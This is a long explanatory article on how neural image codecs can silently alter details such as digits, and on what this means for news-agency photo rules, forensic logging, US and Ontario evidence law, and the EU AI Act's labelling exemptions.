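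A result test can also be stricter than it sounds. In 2014, AP cut ties with Narciso Contreras, a freelance photographer who had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a Syrian fighter. AP also took all of his photographs out of its public archive. According to a column published by the Canadian Journalism Foundation, some people thought this too harsh because the picture's meaning had not changed. Nieman Reports' *Detecting the Truth in Photos* mentions another AP freelancer, who lost his job for removing his own shadow. AP evidently prohibits changes to a picture's content even when they are unimportant.

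The next table applies both tests to five photographs, including the running example of a police helmet whose number changes from 48 to 46.

| What happened to the photograph | Tool test | Result test |
|---|---|---|
| A retoucher removes a video camera by hand | Passes, if the test covers only AI | Fails |
| An AI filter reduces noise and leaves every object intact | Fails at Getty, may pass at World Press Photo | Passes |
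| A neural codec compresses the picture and changes no detail | Depends on whether a codec counts as a tool | Passes |
| A neural codec turns the 48 into a 46 | Depends on whether a codec counts as a tool | Fails |
| Heavy JPEG compression makes the 48 unreadable | Passes | Doubtful: the number is lost, but the damage is visible |

The tool test has the same result for both neurally compressed pictures, although only one is inaccurate. An agency that counted a codec as an AI tool would have to reject every picture that had gone through one, including the many accurate ones, while an agency that didn't would accept the inaccurate picture with the 46.

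Getty's phrase "post-production tools" most naturally means software that someone chooses for editing, so it probably doesn't cover a messaging app's codec. AP's ban is harder to interpret. HiFiC's decoder is a generator, and in the Paris picture it removed people from a lawn, which AP forbids staff to do with generative AI. But nobody in the story of Cassandre and Tiresias used the decoder in order to remove people.

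AI enlarging is the practice in these rules most similar to neural compression, because both can fill in plausible detail. World Press Photo's reason for banning AI enlarging therefore also applies to generative decoders, at least at low bitrates. An archived World Press Photo page from 2023 described a photograph as a record of light captured on a sensor or film, and the strokes of the false 6 on the helmet are not a record of light from the scene.

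The contest's ban on removing information makes sense only if "information" means content that a person could recognise, such as an object or a number. Every lossy codec removes some information, including the JPEG encoder in the cameras whose files the contest accepts. Read this way, the ban covers roughly the same errors as the term "miscompression", and it would allow accurate neurally compressed pictures.

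An editor using the result test would correctly reject the 46, but only if someone notices it. An editor who has only the received copy cannot apply the test. AFP's wording is also ambiguous, because "to give a misleading or false picture" could refer to the editor's purpose or to the effect on the viewer. A codec has no purpose, so if the phrase refers to purpose, the rule would not cover changes made by a codec. World Press Photo's rule against altering content doesn't mention intent, so a photographer who entered a copy saved from a messaging app could be excluded for a change the app had made.

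### From the camera to the publisher's site

A news photograph may pass through six kinds of software before a reader shares it, and any of them could use a neural codec.

| Stage | When neural compression could enter | Who could notice a changed detail |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or phone | When the device saves its first file | The photographer, from memory or a RAW file |
| Messaging or upload app | When the app shrinks the picture for sending | The sender, if the app shows the delivered copy |
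| Picture desk | When an editor exports the picture or the archive converts it | An editor who has both versions |
| Agency feed | When the agency makes smaller copies for clients | Agency staff, by checking against the archive |
| Publisher's site | When the site or its delivery network makes copies for phones | Web staff, by checking against the agency's copy |
| Reader's app | When a reader forwards the picture | A reader who also opens the publisher's page |

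If compression changes a detail after the agency has archived a good copy, only certain versions are affected, and the agency can replace them. If the change happens earlier, the altered detail goes to every client and stays in the archive, where a historian may find it decades later.

The person who prepares a picture often did not see the event. *The use of Photoshop* (2015), a repost of Reuters' rules, limits photographers in the field to little more than cropping, resizing and setting levels, and leaves sharpening and basic colour correction to picture desks with calibrated screens. This is sensible for colour, which is hard to judge on a laptop in bright sunlight. But if the desk sharpens a neurally compressed copy, a digit invented by the compression will look even more convincing.

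A large agency also cannot check every image by eye. AP was sending out about 3,000 images a day when *Detecting the Truth in Photos* appeared. If all of them had first been through a neural codec at the high setting, and 12 percent contained a miscompression (the more cautious of the two estimates from Hofer and Böhme's dataset), 360 images a day would be affected. An editor who spent one minute comparing each image with its original would need 50 hours to check a day's output. Unless software did the comparison, a desk could realistically check only the details that a story relies on.

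The messaging stage is probably the weakest, especially for pictures from non-journalists. Tijerino writes in *Photojournalists call for new ethical guidelines to address changing media landscape* that civilians as well as journalists have been filming and photographing US immigration agents, in a period that included the killings of Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minnesota. Several apps may have re-saved an eyewitness picture before it reaches a newsroom, and the sender may not have taken it.

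People are also tempted to run a dim or distant frame through an AI enhancer before passing it on. Getty's rule would exclude the enhanced version, and AP requires pictures from the internet to be accurate and unmanipulated. If the enhanced version is itself the news, for example because a politician has shown it in public, a news desk should publish it with a clear statement of who altered it and how, as AP's caption rule suggests. Otherwise it should use the original, however poor. Viewers can see that a blurred object in someone's hand is unidentifiable, but sharpening may make it look like a phone or a gun.

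### Kill notices and corrections

If an agency finds that a picture it has sent out breaks its rules, it can issue a kill notice, which stops distribution immediately. The notice cannot remove copies that clients have already printed or that readers have saved.

The best-known recent example is a photograph of the Princess of Wales and her children, which Kensington Palace released in March 2024 and AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty withdrew within hours. AP pointed to a misalignment at Princess Charlotte's left hand. The next day the princess apologised and said she had been experimenting with editing, but the palace did not release the unedited picture. According to The Conversation, the withdrawal meant only that the editing went beyond what the agencies accept, not that the photograph was fake or AI-generated.

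Editors caught the problem because the edit had left a visible flaw. A similar inspection would probably miss a 46 on a helmet that had no such flaw. Without the original, the agency could see that something was wrong but could not publish a correct version.

A correction is usually better than a bare kill notice for a miscompression. Clients associate kills with manipulation, and a photographer whose picture disappears without explanation may have trouble selling the next one. An agency that still has the original can withdraw the faulty copy, send a replacement and, once it has reproduced the error from the original, state that compression caused it. AP's general correction rules suit this approach. Staff must label a correction as such, tell client editors through notes or metadata, and tell the public somewhere visible, such as the caption. When AP corrects an error from a previous day,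 it also asks clients who used the wrong information to publish the correction.

### What a picture desk could do now

Ethics codes are unlikely to settle the matter soon. The Society of Professional Journalists is revising its code for the first time in 12 years, partly because of AI, but the new text was still a draft in September 2026 (Noveck, 2026, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*). The 967-word draft covers all of journalism, and nobody can enforce it. The photographers Tijerino interviewed also want new guidance, mainly on access, personal safety and AI-generated images. Rules on codecs belong in a picture desk's technical instructions, which an editor can change quickly.

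**A newsroom could ban neural codecs before the archive copy is made.** Staff photographers would upload camera files through the newsroom's own system, or send them as documents through a messaging app if it leaves documents unchanged. Uploads would take longer, which matters to someone trying to leave a protest. At the rates in the Paris example, 40 photographs take up 76 megabytes as JPEGs and about 10 with HiFiC. Over a mobile connection that uploads one megabit per second, the JPEGs would take about ten minutes and the HiFiC files about 80 seconds.

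A desk could reduce the delay by accepting neurally compressed copies as previews. The editor would choose two or three pictures, and the photographer would send only those as full files. The desk would have to prohibit publishing the previews, but someone will eventually break that rule on a busy night.

A ban is also hard to enforce on people outside the staff. An eyewitness won't know which codec an app uses, and the app's maker can change it in an update. The newsroom could keep a list of approved apps, much as The New York Times singled out one version of Photoshop, but someone would have to test each app again after every update.

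News organisations should keep the original camera files. World Press Photo's procedure shows that photographers can supply them when a prize depends on it. For a daily news service, storage is a manageable expense. If a RAW file takes up 25 megabytes, an agency that handles 3,000 pictures a day would need about 27 terabytes a year. Small newspapers could instead require photographers to keep the files for a fixed period.

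The greater drawback of keeping originals is the risk to people in the pictures. An original may record where it was taken, or show a face that the newsroom obscured before publication. Reuters does not voluntarily hand unpublished material to the authorities and considers challenging court orders for it. A large archive of originals would give police and litigants more to ask for, so a newsroom should decide in advance who can open the files and when to delete them.

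Keeping the original lets an editor check a doubtful detail and correct the record later, though it does not prevent errors. The agencies could not do this with the palace's photograph.

**Captions need to mention compression only where a detail matters.** Two earlier news agency policies called for captions to disclose techniques that could give a false impression, but not routine ones. An early AP policy on electronic imaging, quoted in Nieman Reports' *Photojournalism Dead?*, required captions to state when a picture's colour or tonality was abnormal. Reuters' 2007 rules asked photographers to name special lenses, such as tilt-shift lenses, which can make a real street look like a model.

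If an image has been compressed, the desk would check any number, name, badge or face the story relies on against the original or with the photographer. If that is impossible, the caption would say that the detail is unconfirmed. The caption is easy to add, but the check takes a phone call, sometimes to someone who is still in danger or has no signal.

This approach works only if an editor recognises that a detail is important before knowing that it is wrong. Helmet numbers are obvious details to check, but when people are missing from a crowd, as in the Paris picture, the editor has nothing to check. A desk that relies on captions should therefore also ask the photographer for a short written description of the scene.

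## Documenting processed images for forensic work and courts

Forensic laboratories preserved originals and logged their processing steps long before neural compression existed. This routine works well when someone enhances an image after collecting it. It offers less protection when the camera itself has changed a detail, because the preserved original is then already wrong.

### From the recorder to the exhibit

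In the United States, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) writes consensus guidance for examiners. Its *Image Processing Guidelines* accept any processing if the examiner preserves the original, works on a copy, and documents the steps well enough for a comparably trained person to understand them. SWGIT's older *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement* also assumes that the original still exists.

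For a shop's surveillance recorder, good practice has six steps:

1. Copy the native file, which is the file in the format the recorder itself wrote. Filming the monitor with a phone is quicker but adds another round of compression, and the recorder's export function may re-encode the pictures too.
2. Compute the file's hash at once, and note it with the date, the time and the recorder's model and software version.
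3. Store this file as the master, where nobody can overwrite it. Start the chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it.
4. Make a working copy and check that its hash matches the master's.
5. Log every operation in order, with the program, version and settings. "Sharpened" is too vague, but "unsharp mask, radius 1.5 pixels, amount 80 percent" lets someone else do the same thing.
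6. Have another examiner start from the master, follow the log and compare the results.

The order of operations matters because later steps can exaggerate the damage from earlier ones. SWGDE's 2016 *Image Processing Guidelines* illustrates this with a picture that was compressed by JPEG at a ratio of 15:1 and then sharpened with edge enhancement. The sharpening makes the edges of JPEG's blocks stand out along with the edges of real objects. For a colour picture, 15:1 is 1.6 bits per pixel, about ten times as much data as HiFiC used for the Paris crowd.

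Laboratories also need to validate a method by testing it on material where they already know the right answer. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code requires validation for the work it covers. Validation is especially important for generative tools. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), a reference document on facial recognition on the website of the US standards agency NIST, notes that some of them add "artificial pixel information" to make a picture look better. Examiners can record in a log that they used such a tool, but laboratories have to test it to find out how often it gets a face or a digit wrong.

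SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025), written to help examiners and lawyers with disputes over admissibility, says examiners should have enough training and experience in image science to form conclusions in the field on which they give an opinion. Someone who can operate an AI enhancer but can't explain its errors would not meet that standard.

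### What the log must add for a neural codec

Another examiner can usually see the same picture from a conventional JPEG with just the file and the name of the program, but an image compressed with a neural codec requires more detailed documentation.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Codec, encoder version and a hash of the model's weights | An update can change the weights while the product keeps its name |
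| Bits per pixel, and any areas the encoder favoured | Miscompressions are much more common at low bitrates |
| Decoder, synthesis network and any realism setting | One file can produce several slightly different pictures |
| Device, operating system and processor | The same network can give slightly different pixels on different machines |
| Every other save, before or after | A later JPEG save can hide the neural codec |
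| Whether a less compressed version exists, and who has it | Without one, nobody may be able to check a disputed detail |

Naming the compression standard is not enough to document how an image was encoded. Compression standards specify how to decode a file but, as Hofer explains, deliberately leave much of the encoding to the software maker, so two encoders can both comply with JPEG AI and preserve different information from the same scene.

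A manufacturer that refuses to publish its model weights could still give the examiner a hash of them, which would identify the model without revealing it. But the other side's expert would need the model itself, or supervised access to it, to repeat the compression.

The laboratory should save the decoded frame in a lossless format and hash that file too. Otherwise the examiner may study one version of the picture while the jury sees a slightly different one on a courtroom laptop.

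When two examiners decode the same file on different machines, they should compare the disputed detail separately from the rest of the frame. Suppose a digit covers 15 by 25 pixels in a 1080p frame and its brightness changes by 100 steps out of 255. The average difference across the frame rises by only 0.02 steps, so a test of overall similarity would miss a change that turns a 6 into an 8.

A hash taken after compression cannot reveal this kind of error either, since it proves only that the file has not changed since then.

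### A number plate with no original

A hypothetical camera in a parking garage compresses each frame with a neural codec before sending it to the recorder. One frame shows a dark hatchback leaving after a robbery. The plate is sharp and reads KRV 638. The manufacturer has named the codec and bitrate, but nobody has an uncompressed version of the frame.

The examiner should read the plate before learning the suspect's number, because a person who expects a particular digit is more likely to see it. To show the plate to the court, the examiner can enlarge the image by repeating pixels, which adds no new detail. An AI enhancer would be a bad choice because it could add false strokes to any that the codec had already introduced.

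The laboratory then obtains the same camera model and photographs 200 plates with known numbers at the same distance and in similar light. Each plate has three digits, for 600 in total. Twelve digits come out as a different but cleanly formed digit, an error rate of 2 percent, while all the letters come out correctly.

An examiner who reported only that 2 percent average would make this frame look much more reliable than it is. All twelve errors are confusions among 3, 6 and 8, which account for about 180 of the 600 digits. The error rate for these digits is therefore 12/180, or about 6.7 percent, and KRV 638 contains no other digits. If errors are independent and every confusion among these digits is equally common, the chance that at least one digit in the plate is wrong is 1 − (168/180)³, or about 19 percent.

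The examiner can properly report that the file has not changed since the police collected it, that the decoded frame appears to show KRV 638, and that the codec sometimes replaces a 3, 6 or 8 with another of these digits. The report should include the test results and conditions. It can also list the 27 plate numbers (3 × 3 × 3) that the frame might represent. If only two of them belong to dark hatchbacks of the right model, the police have a useful lead. If the suspect owns one of those two cars, the examiner can say that the frame is consistent with that car.

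The examiner should not say that the car's number was KRV 638, or that the reading is reliable because the plate is sharp. The examiner also should not turn the 19 percent into an 81 percent chance that the suspect's car was there. That probability also depends on evidence outside the picture, such as where the car was that evening and how many similar cars there are.

If the examiner cannot identify the codec or test the camera, they have no error rate to report. The plate number is then an unconfirmed reading that the police can use to look for other evidence. Additional frames would help, but less than one might expect, because a codec that compressed the same plate ten times under nearly the same conditions may have introduced the same error each time.

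### State v. Puloka

The best-known US ruling on AI-processed pictures concerns deliberate enhancement. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges in Washington State over a 2021 shooting outside a bar, and said he had acted in self-defence. A bystander filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone and shared the video on Snapchat. According to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, a defence expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, processed seven videos with at least one AI tool because they were low-resolution and had a lot of motion blur.

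Racherbaeumer had worked with video since 1993 but had no forensic training. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, he ran the bystander's video through a Topaz Labs program, which sharpened objects and smoothed blocky edges, and then processed it further in Adobe Premiere Pro. He did not know what videos the program's model had been trained on, whether the program used generative AI, or whether forensic video analysts used it.

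The prosecution's expert, Grant Fredericks, was a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about as often for the defence as for the prosecution or plaintiff. He found that the enhanced video had about sixteen times as many pixels as the source, roughly four times as many in each direction, and that objects in it had changed shape and colour.

Fredericks did not object to enlargement itself. Analysts have used several enlargement methods for decades, and anyone can repeat them. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 0 and 100, and an analyst enlarges the row four times. The nearest neighbour method copies each value four times, giving 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, 100. Bilinear interpolation makes the values rise steadily between the two, giving 0, 0, 12.5, 37.5, 62.5, 87.5, 100, 100. Neither method adds information to the source, and another expert can check both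 results by hand. A trained model, however, might put a sharp edge anywhere between the two original pixels.

The enhancement had also removed evidence about the recording's reliability. Video files store some frames in full and reconstruct others from neighbouring frames, and the compression damage helps analysts tell them apart. Fredericks said that analysts could no longer do this with the Topaz version. The defence expert had smoothed away the compression blocks for clarity, but forensic analysts use those blocks to identify which details to distrust.

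Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. Washington follows the Frye test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in its field before a court admits the results. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the enhancement program was popular with filmmakers, but the judge decided that the relevant field was forensic video analysis, which had not accepted it. In passages quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He also feared that it would confuse the issues, muddle eyewitness testimony and lead to a time-consuming trial within a trial.

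The ruling did limited harm to the defence. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the unaltered video was already in evidence, and another defence expert could base his testimony on it.

Puloka is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other courts, and federal courts treat general acceptance as only one factor among several. But its main reasons would also matter under the federal test, because nobody had measured the program's error rate or could explain its output. Repeating the work may not have helped much either. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* notes that the same AI tool can produce different results from the same video, depending on its starting parameters and random numbers.

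### Processing that no party chose

Puloka was a relatively easy case because the defence had chosen the tool and the court could use the source instead. The same reasoning would be much harder to apply to a camera with a built-in neural codec. In the garage robbery, nobody involved chose the compression, and excluding the frame would leave no picture of the car.

The Snapchat video used as the source in Puloka had already passed through a phone and an app. If either had used a neural codec, the court would have rejected the enhanced video but relied on a source that also contained pixels made by a model.

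Courts should therefore place different duties on a party who enhances a picture and one who only submits a picture from a camera. Anyone who enhances a picture should have to justify the tool, supply the log and hand over the source image. For a picture from a camera, the party should have to disclose what is known about the codec and keep the earliest file. It would be unreasonable to expect a shopkeeper, for example, to explain a neural network, but the court could get that information from the manufacturer.

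This does not mean that built-in compression deserves more trust, because false strokes in a digit are just as false when nobody chose the software that produced them. A sensible compromise would be to admit the garage frame as evidence that a dark hatchback left at a certain time, but not as proof of its plate number without supporting evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 105 already lets judges limit evidence to a proper purpose and instruct the jury accordingly.

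The other side also needs to know about the processing. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* argues that police and prosecutors have a motive to leave AI steps out of their reports, because disclosure can make an identification easier to challenge. The magazine favours the defence, but the concern is reasonable. A detective who enhances a face, recognises someone and then cites only the original frame has hidden the step the recognition depended on.

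### Authentication, duplicates and experts under the US rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence don't mention neural compression. The table applies the main rules to the garage frame.

| Rule | What it asks for | Result for the garage frame |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a) | Enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party says it is | Easy to meet, for example with a witness who knows the camera and the garage |
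| 901(b)(9) | One way to do this: showing that a process or system produces an accurate result | Doubtful for small digits, even if the scene as a whole is accurate |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate about such a system, in place of live testimony | The certificate leaves the reliability of the digits open |
| 902(14) | A certificate that copied data match their source, usually by hash | Easy to meet, but the source may already contain the wrong digit |
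| 1001 to 1003 | The original, or a duplicate that "accurately reproduces" it | The compressed file may itself be the original |
| 702 | Expert opinion based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied | Applies to the examiner's opinion, but not clearly to the picture alone |

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by Judge Jesse Furman, chair of the federal committee that drafts these rules, includes a proposed note emphasizing that certification under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity and does not assure reliability. A shop's security manager could truthfully certify that the frame came from the camera without knowing how the codec handles the digit 8.

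The rules on duplicates matter when someone offers a neurally compressed copy of a photograph that also exists in a better version. A duplicate is admissible to the same extent as the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make it unfair to use the copy.

A party offering the copy could argue that the definition covers any electronic process that reproduces the original accurately, and that an accurate copy has never had to be identical. Photocopies lose shades of grey and JPEGs lose fine texture, yet people routinely use both as copies. Most neurally compressed pictures at moderate bitrates contain no miscompression. If an opponent questions a specific detail, the judge can require the original on grounds of fairness.

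The opponent could reply that a copy with a 6 where the original has an 8 is not accurate, even if the rest of the picture looks good. Unlike a bad photocopy, such a copy may look undamaged, so an opponent who has never seen the original may have no specific detail to point to. The fairness exception would then offer little protection.

The party opposing the copy has the stronger argument when the case depends on a small detail, but not when the picture only has to show something large, such as a blocked doorway. A judge can avoid much of the dispute by asking for a better version of the image whenever one exists.

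The duplicates rules provide almost no safeguard in the garage case because there is no better version. The compressed file is the first recording anyone kept, so it is probably the original. Rule 1001 also counts any readable output of electronically stored information as an original if it accurately reflects that information. Two JPEG AI decoders could therefore produce two slightly different "originals" from one file. If a better version once existed but someone lost it without bad faith, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of what it showed.

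Rule 702 offers more protection because the party calling an expert must show that the opinion is more likely than not to be reliable. But jurors can read a number plate without an expert. If the prosecution just shows them the frame, they may read a sharp KRV 638 and never hear that the codec confuses 6 with 8. The defence would have to know enough about the codec to raise the issue.

### The stalled proposals on AI evidence

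Federal rule-makers have tried to close a similar gap for AI output. Proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would apply the tests of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert. The committee revised it in May 2026 after mixed comments. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. It would also require advance notice to the other side.

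The revised rule probably would not cover an ordinary photograph from a neural codec. It applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it, and "this is what the camera recorded" is not normally an expert opinion. The rule is more likely to cover an AI-enhanced frame, because such a frame amounts to a claim about what an unreadable area looked like. The draft note is not law, but it is a useful checklist for this kind of evidence. According to Furman, judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, which records it keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output.

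The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes but has not proposed it for adoption. The party challenging an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated it, in whole or in part. If the challenger did so, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognised the scene would ordinarily no longer be enough, because a good fake could deceive the witness.

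It is unclear whether this draft would cover a miscompression. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that imitate the characteristics of input data to create "derived synthetic content", which describes HiFiC's decoder well. But "fabricated" suggests an intent to make a false picture. An earlier draft from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules covered items "altered or fabricated" by AI, and "altered" fits a changed digit much better. Restoring "altered" would also let more people challenge genuine photographs, so the rule would need an exception for routine compression that left the disputed details intact.

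Even the narrower draft could cause trouble for an honest photographer. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested listing facts that could support a first showing of fabrication, including missing metadata, unexplained compression artifacts, and the absence of the native file when someone offers a derivative. A genuine photograph that a witness received through a messaging app could easily have all three. A deepfake detector that misclassifies neural compression as generation would strengthen the challenge. A record of the codec would at least explain the artifacts.

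Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The judiciary opened a new comment period in August 2026, but U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) lists only two evidence rules, 104 and 902. Those amendments concern standards of proof and the records of Native American tribes. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The committee heard from technical experts at its October meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

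One reason for the delay is a lack of cases. Only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey (1.6 percent) had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Brinsa adds that most of the 15 had faced only one. The survey covers only challenges that someone raised. Brinsa describes a Texas prosecution in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, although nobody has established that AI produced them. Miscompressions would be even harder to count, since both sides may believe the picture is accurate.

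### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

Recent decisions show that courts want a specific reason to doubt a recording. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a sexual abuse conviction that rested partly on a video. The police never recovered the device that recorded it and could not establish the file's digital history. But the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her own body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held that her identification was enough to authenticate the video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

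The defendant also argued that the video was a questionable copy because AI can produce convincing fakes. The court rejected this argument because his lawyer offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. Iowa's rule on duplicates resembles the federal one.

A neural codec could make a similar case harder. Miscompressions are known to change details such as tattoos, so a defendant who could show that a low-bitrate codec had processed the video would have a concrete reason to question the tattoo evidence. But a codec is very unlikely to alter the tattoo, the room, the clothes and the person's body so that they all happened to match the victim's description. Courts should weigh the details separately and ask how many of them would have to be wrong for the identification to be mistaken.

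An Arizona ruling shows that openly disclosing the use of AI does not make a picture reliable. Gabriel Horcasitas received 10.5 years for manslaughter after the victim's sister played a video in which an AI-generated version of her brother addressed the court. The figure said at the start that AI had recreated him. *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence because the judge had relied on an unreliable video. The case is very different from enhancement or compression, since no camera had recorded the speech. But a party offering an AI-enhanced image of a number plate should not expect the label "AI-enhanced" to replace a validation test.

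Canadian courts have taken a similar approach to unsupported claims. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario judge accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new guidance for judges that cites the case. Under the guidance, which creates no new law, judges should decide such a claim on the rest of the evidence, using familiar tools such as chain of custody and cross-examination, and should not accept or dismiss it merely because deepfakes exist.

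### Ontario's proposed rules

Ontario plans to go further with new rules for civil cases. Wilbur reported in early November that the province's Civil Rules Committee had sent a heavily amended draft to the attorney general and that revised text was due that month (*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, 2026).

Under the draft, if a party acknowledges that an AI system produced evidence in whole or in part, the court may ask for the system's name, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and proof that it is valid and reliable. If a party does not disclose this and the court finds that the material is AI-generated, the court will presume it inadmissible.

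These rules would work well for deliberate enhancement. A party in Puloka's position would have to name the program and show that it was reliable, and would risk having the evidence excluded if they concealed the enhancement. The demand for training data might be hard to meet, since Racherbaeumer did not have that information and a software company may refuse to provide it. But a court can reasonably hold this against a party who could have chosen a different tool.

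The scheme is poorly suited to neural compression, because an opponent could argue that the decoder's trained model had produced the photograph "in part". A tenant who sends the court a picture of a leaking ceiling through a messaging app that uses neural compression would then be offering undisclosed AI-generated evidence without knowing it. The presumption would work against the tenant, the person least able to explain the codec, and the landlord could use a technicality to attack a picture that clearly shows the leak.

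The drafters could avoid this by excluding automatic compression from the presumption while letting the court ask about the codec when a small detail is in dispute. The tenant would have to keep the original and say which app sent the copy. If the parties disputed a water meter reading in the picture, the court could ask to see the original file.

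## Labelling laws and the exemption for compression

The European Union's AI Act treats routine processing more carefully than Ontario's draft rules do. It exempts minor alterations from machine-readable marking, and the European Commission counts compression as a minor alteration as long as the picture keeps its meaning. Neural codecs usually meet that condition, but the law is unclear about what happens when they don't.

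### A mark for software and a notice for viewers

Article 50 of the Act gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Article 50(2) requires the provider to mark the system's output so that software can recognise it as artificially generated or manipulated, and to make sure people can check for the mark. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system. Article 50(4) requires the deployer to tell viewers when a picture is a deep fake, a term that can include an altered photograph of a real event.

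A provider can use a watermark or metadata as its mark, but this does not meet the deployer's duty to disclose. Viewers must be able to notice the deployer's disclosure without special tools, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Pictures made before August need no mark. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower, so an app maker with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

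Article 50(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, contains two exemptions for routine processing. The first applies "to the extent" that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing". The second applies where a system does not "substantially alter" the deployer's input or its semantics, meaning what the picture shows or says. The exemptions are joined by "or", so a provider needs only one.

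### What the Commission counts as routine

The European Commission explained both exemptions in July in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). It had then approved only a draft, which would apply after formal adoption in every official language (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). By early November, the official page described the text as adopted and offered it in 23 languages. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

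Point 90 of the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond this if it changes the content materially, in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent. Point 91 applies much the same test to the alteration exemption and calls for a case-by-case assessment. Under point 92, the provider of software that can make both large and small changes does not have to mark pictures that the software has altered only slightly.

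One entry in the list of examples that follows exempts formatting, format conversion, "technical compression" and noise reduction "without changing the meaning or the substance of the content". That condition could apply to the whole entry or only to noise reduction. Codec makers would prefer the second reading, but it would help them little, because points 90 and 91 already exclude changes that affect meaning from the exemptions.

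The Commission is more lenient than many picture desks. It exempts removing red-eye and obscuring backgrounds, both of which AP forbids. It also exempts sharpening and "pixel filling" for clarity, which could tempt the maker of an AI enhancer to treat all its output as exempt. The Puloka case shows the danger. The prosecution's expert found that objects in the enhanced video had changed shape and colour. An enhancer that does this to a face or a weapon has probably gone beyond standard editing, even if its user only wanted a clearer picture.

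The Commission's examples of edits that fall outside the exemption include removing, replacing or inserting people or objects where this changes the meaning, and altering a person's skin colour. Neural codecs have made both kinds of change, in the Paris photograph and in the face-compression experiments by Qiu and colleagues.

### Does a codec that changes a digit alter the meaning?

Hofer and Böhme asked in April 2026 whether potential miscompressions would count as an alteration of semantics under Article 50(2). The Guidelines, published three months later, mention compression but attach a condition about meaning, so the question remains open.

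A codec maker might first argue that Article 50(2) does not cover codecs at all, but this argument is weak for a neural codec. It may work for a conventional codec, which would not normally be an AI system anyway. The argument relies on the European Commission's exclusion of output that merely reproduces existing content, and of data that an AI system transmits "without any alteration", because a codec is supposed to reproduce a picture. But lossy compression always alters the picture, and a generative decoder fills in detail that the file does not contain. The Commission also had no need to list compression as an exempt activity if it thought that all compression was outside the rule.

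The dispute is therefore about the exemptions, and three points could decide it.

#### The codec or the individual picture

The Act applies the words "not substantially alter" to AI systems, so a provider could argue that a regulator should judge the codec by its normal behaviour. That argument would help a codec at the high setting in Hofer and Böhme's dataset, where most pictures contained no miscompression, but not at the low setting, where most contained some.

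The words "to the extent" allow the same system to be exempt for some of its work and not for the rest. Point 92 follows this approach by focusing on the content that the software altered. The wording therefore fits a picture-by-picture test better than a single decision about the whole codec.

Such a test is very hard to carry out. Suppose a messenger sends a million photographs and 12 percent contain a miscompression, the more cautious estimate for the high setting. If all of these count as substantial alterations, the provider has three choices:

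| What the provider does | Altered pictures marked | Unaltered pictures marked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 0 of 120,000 | 0 |
| Marks everything | 120,000 of 120,000 | 880,000 |
| Uses a detector that catches 80 percent of the altered pictures and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others | 96,000 of 120,000 | 88,000 |

The detector is hypothetical, since no reliable one exists yet. Article 50(2) also requires a marking method to be reliable, which the Commission takes to mean that it accurately distinguishes AI-generated or manipulated content from other content. Marking all million pictures would be simple, but the provider would fail that test for 880,000 of them.

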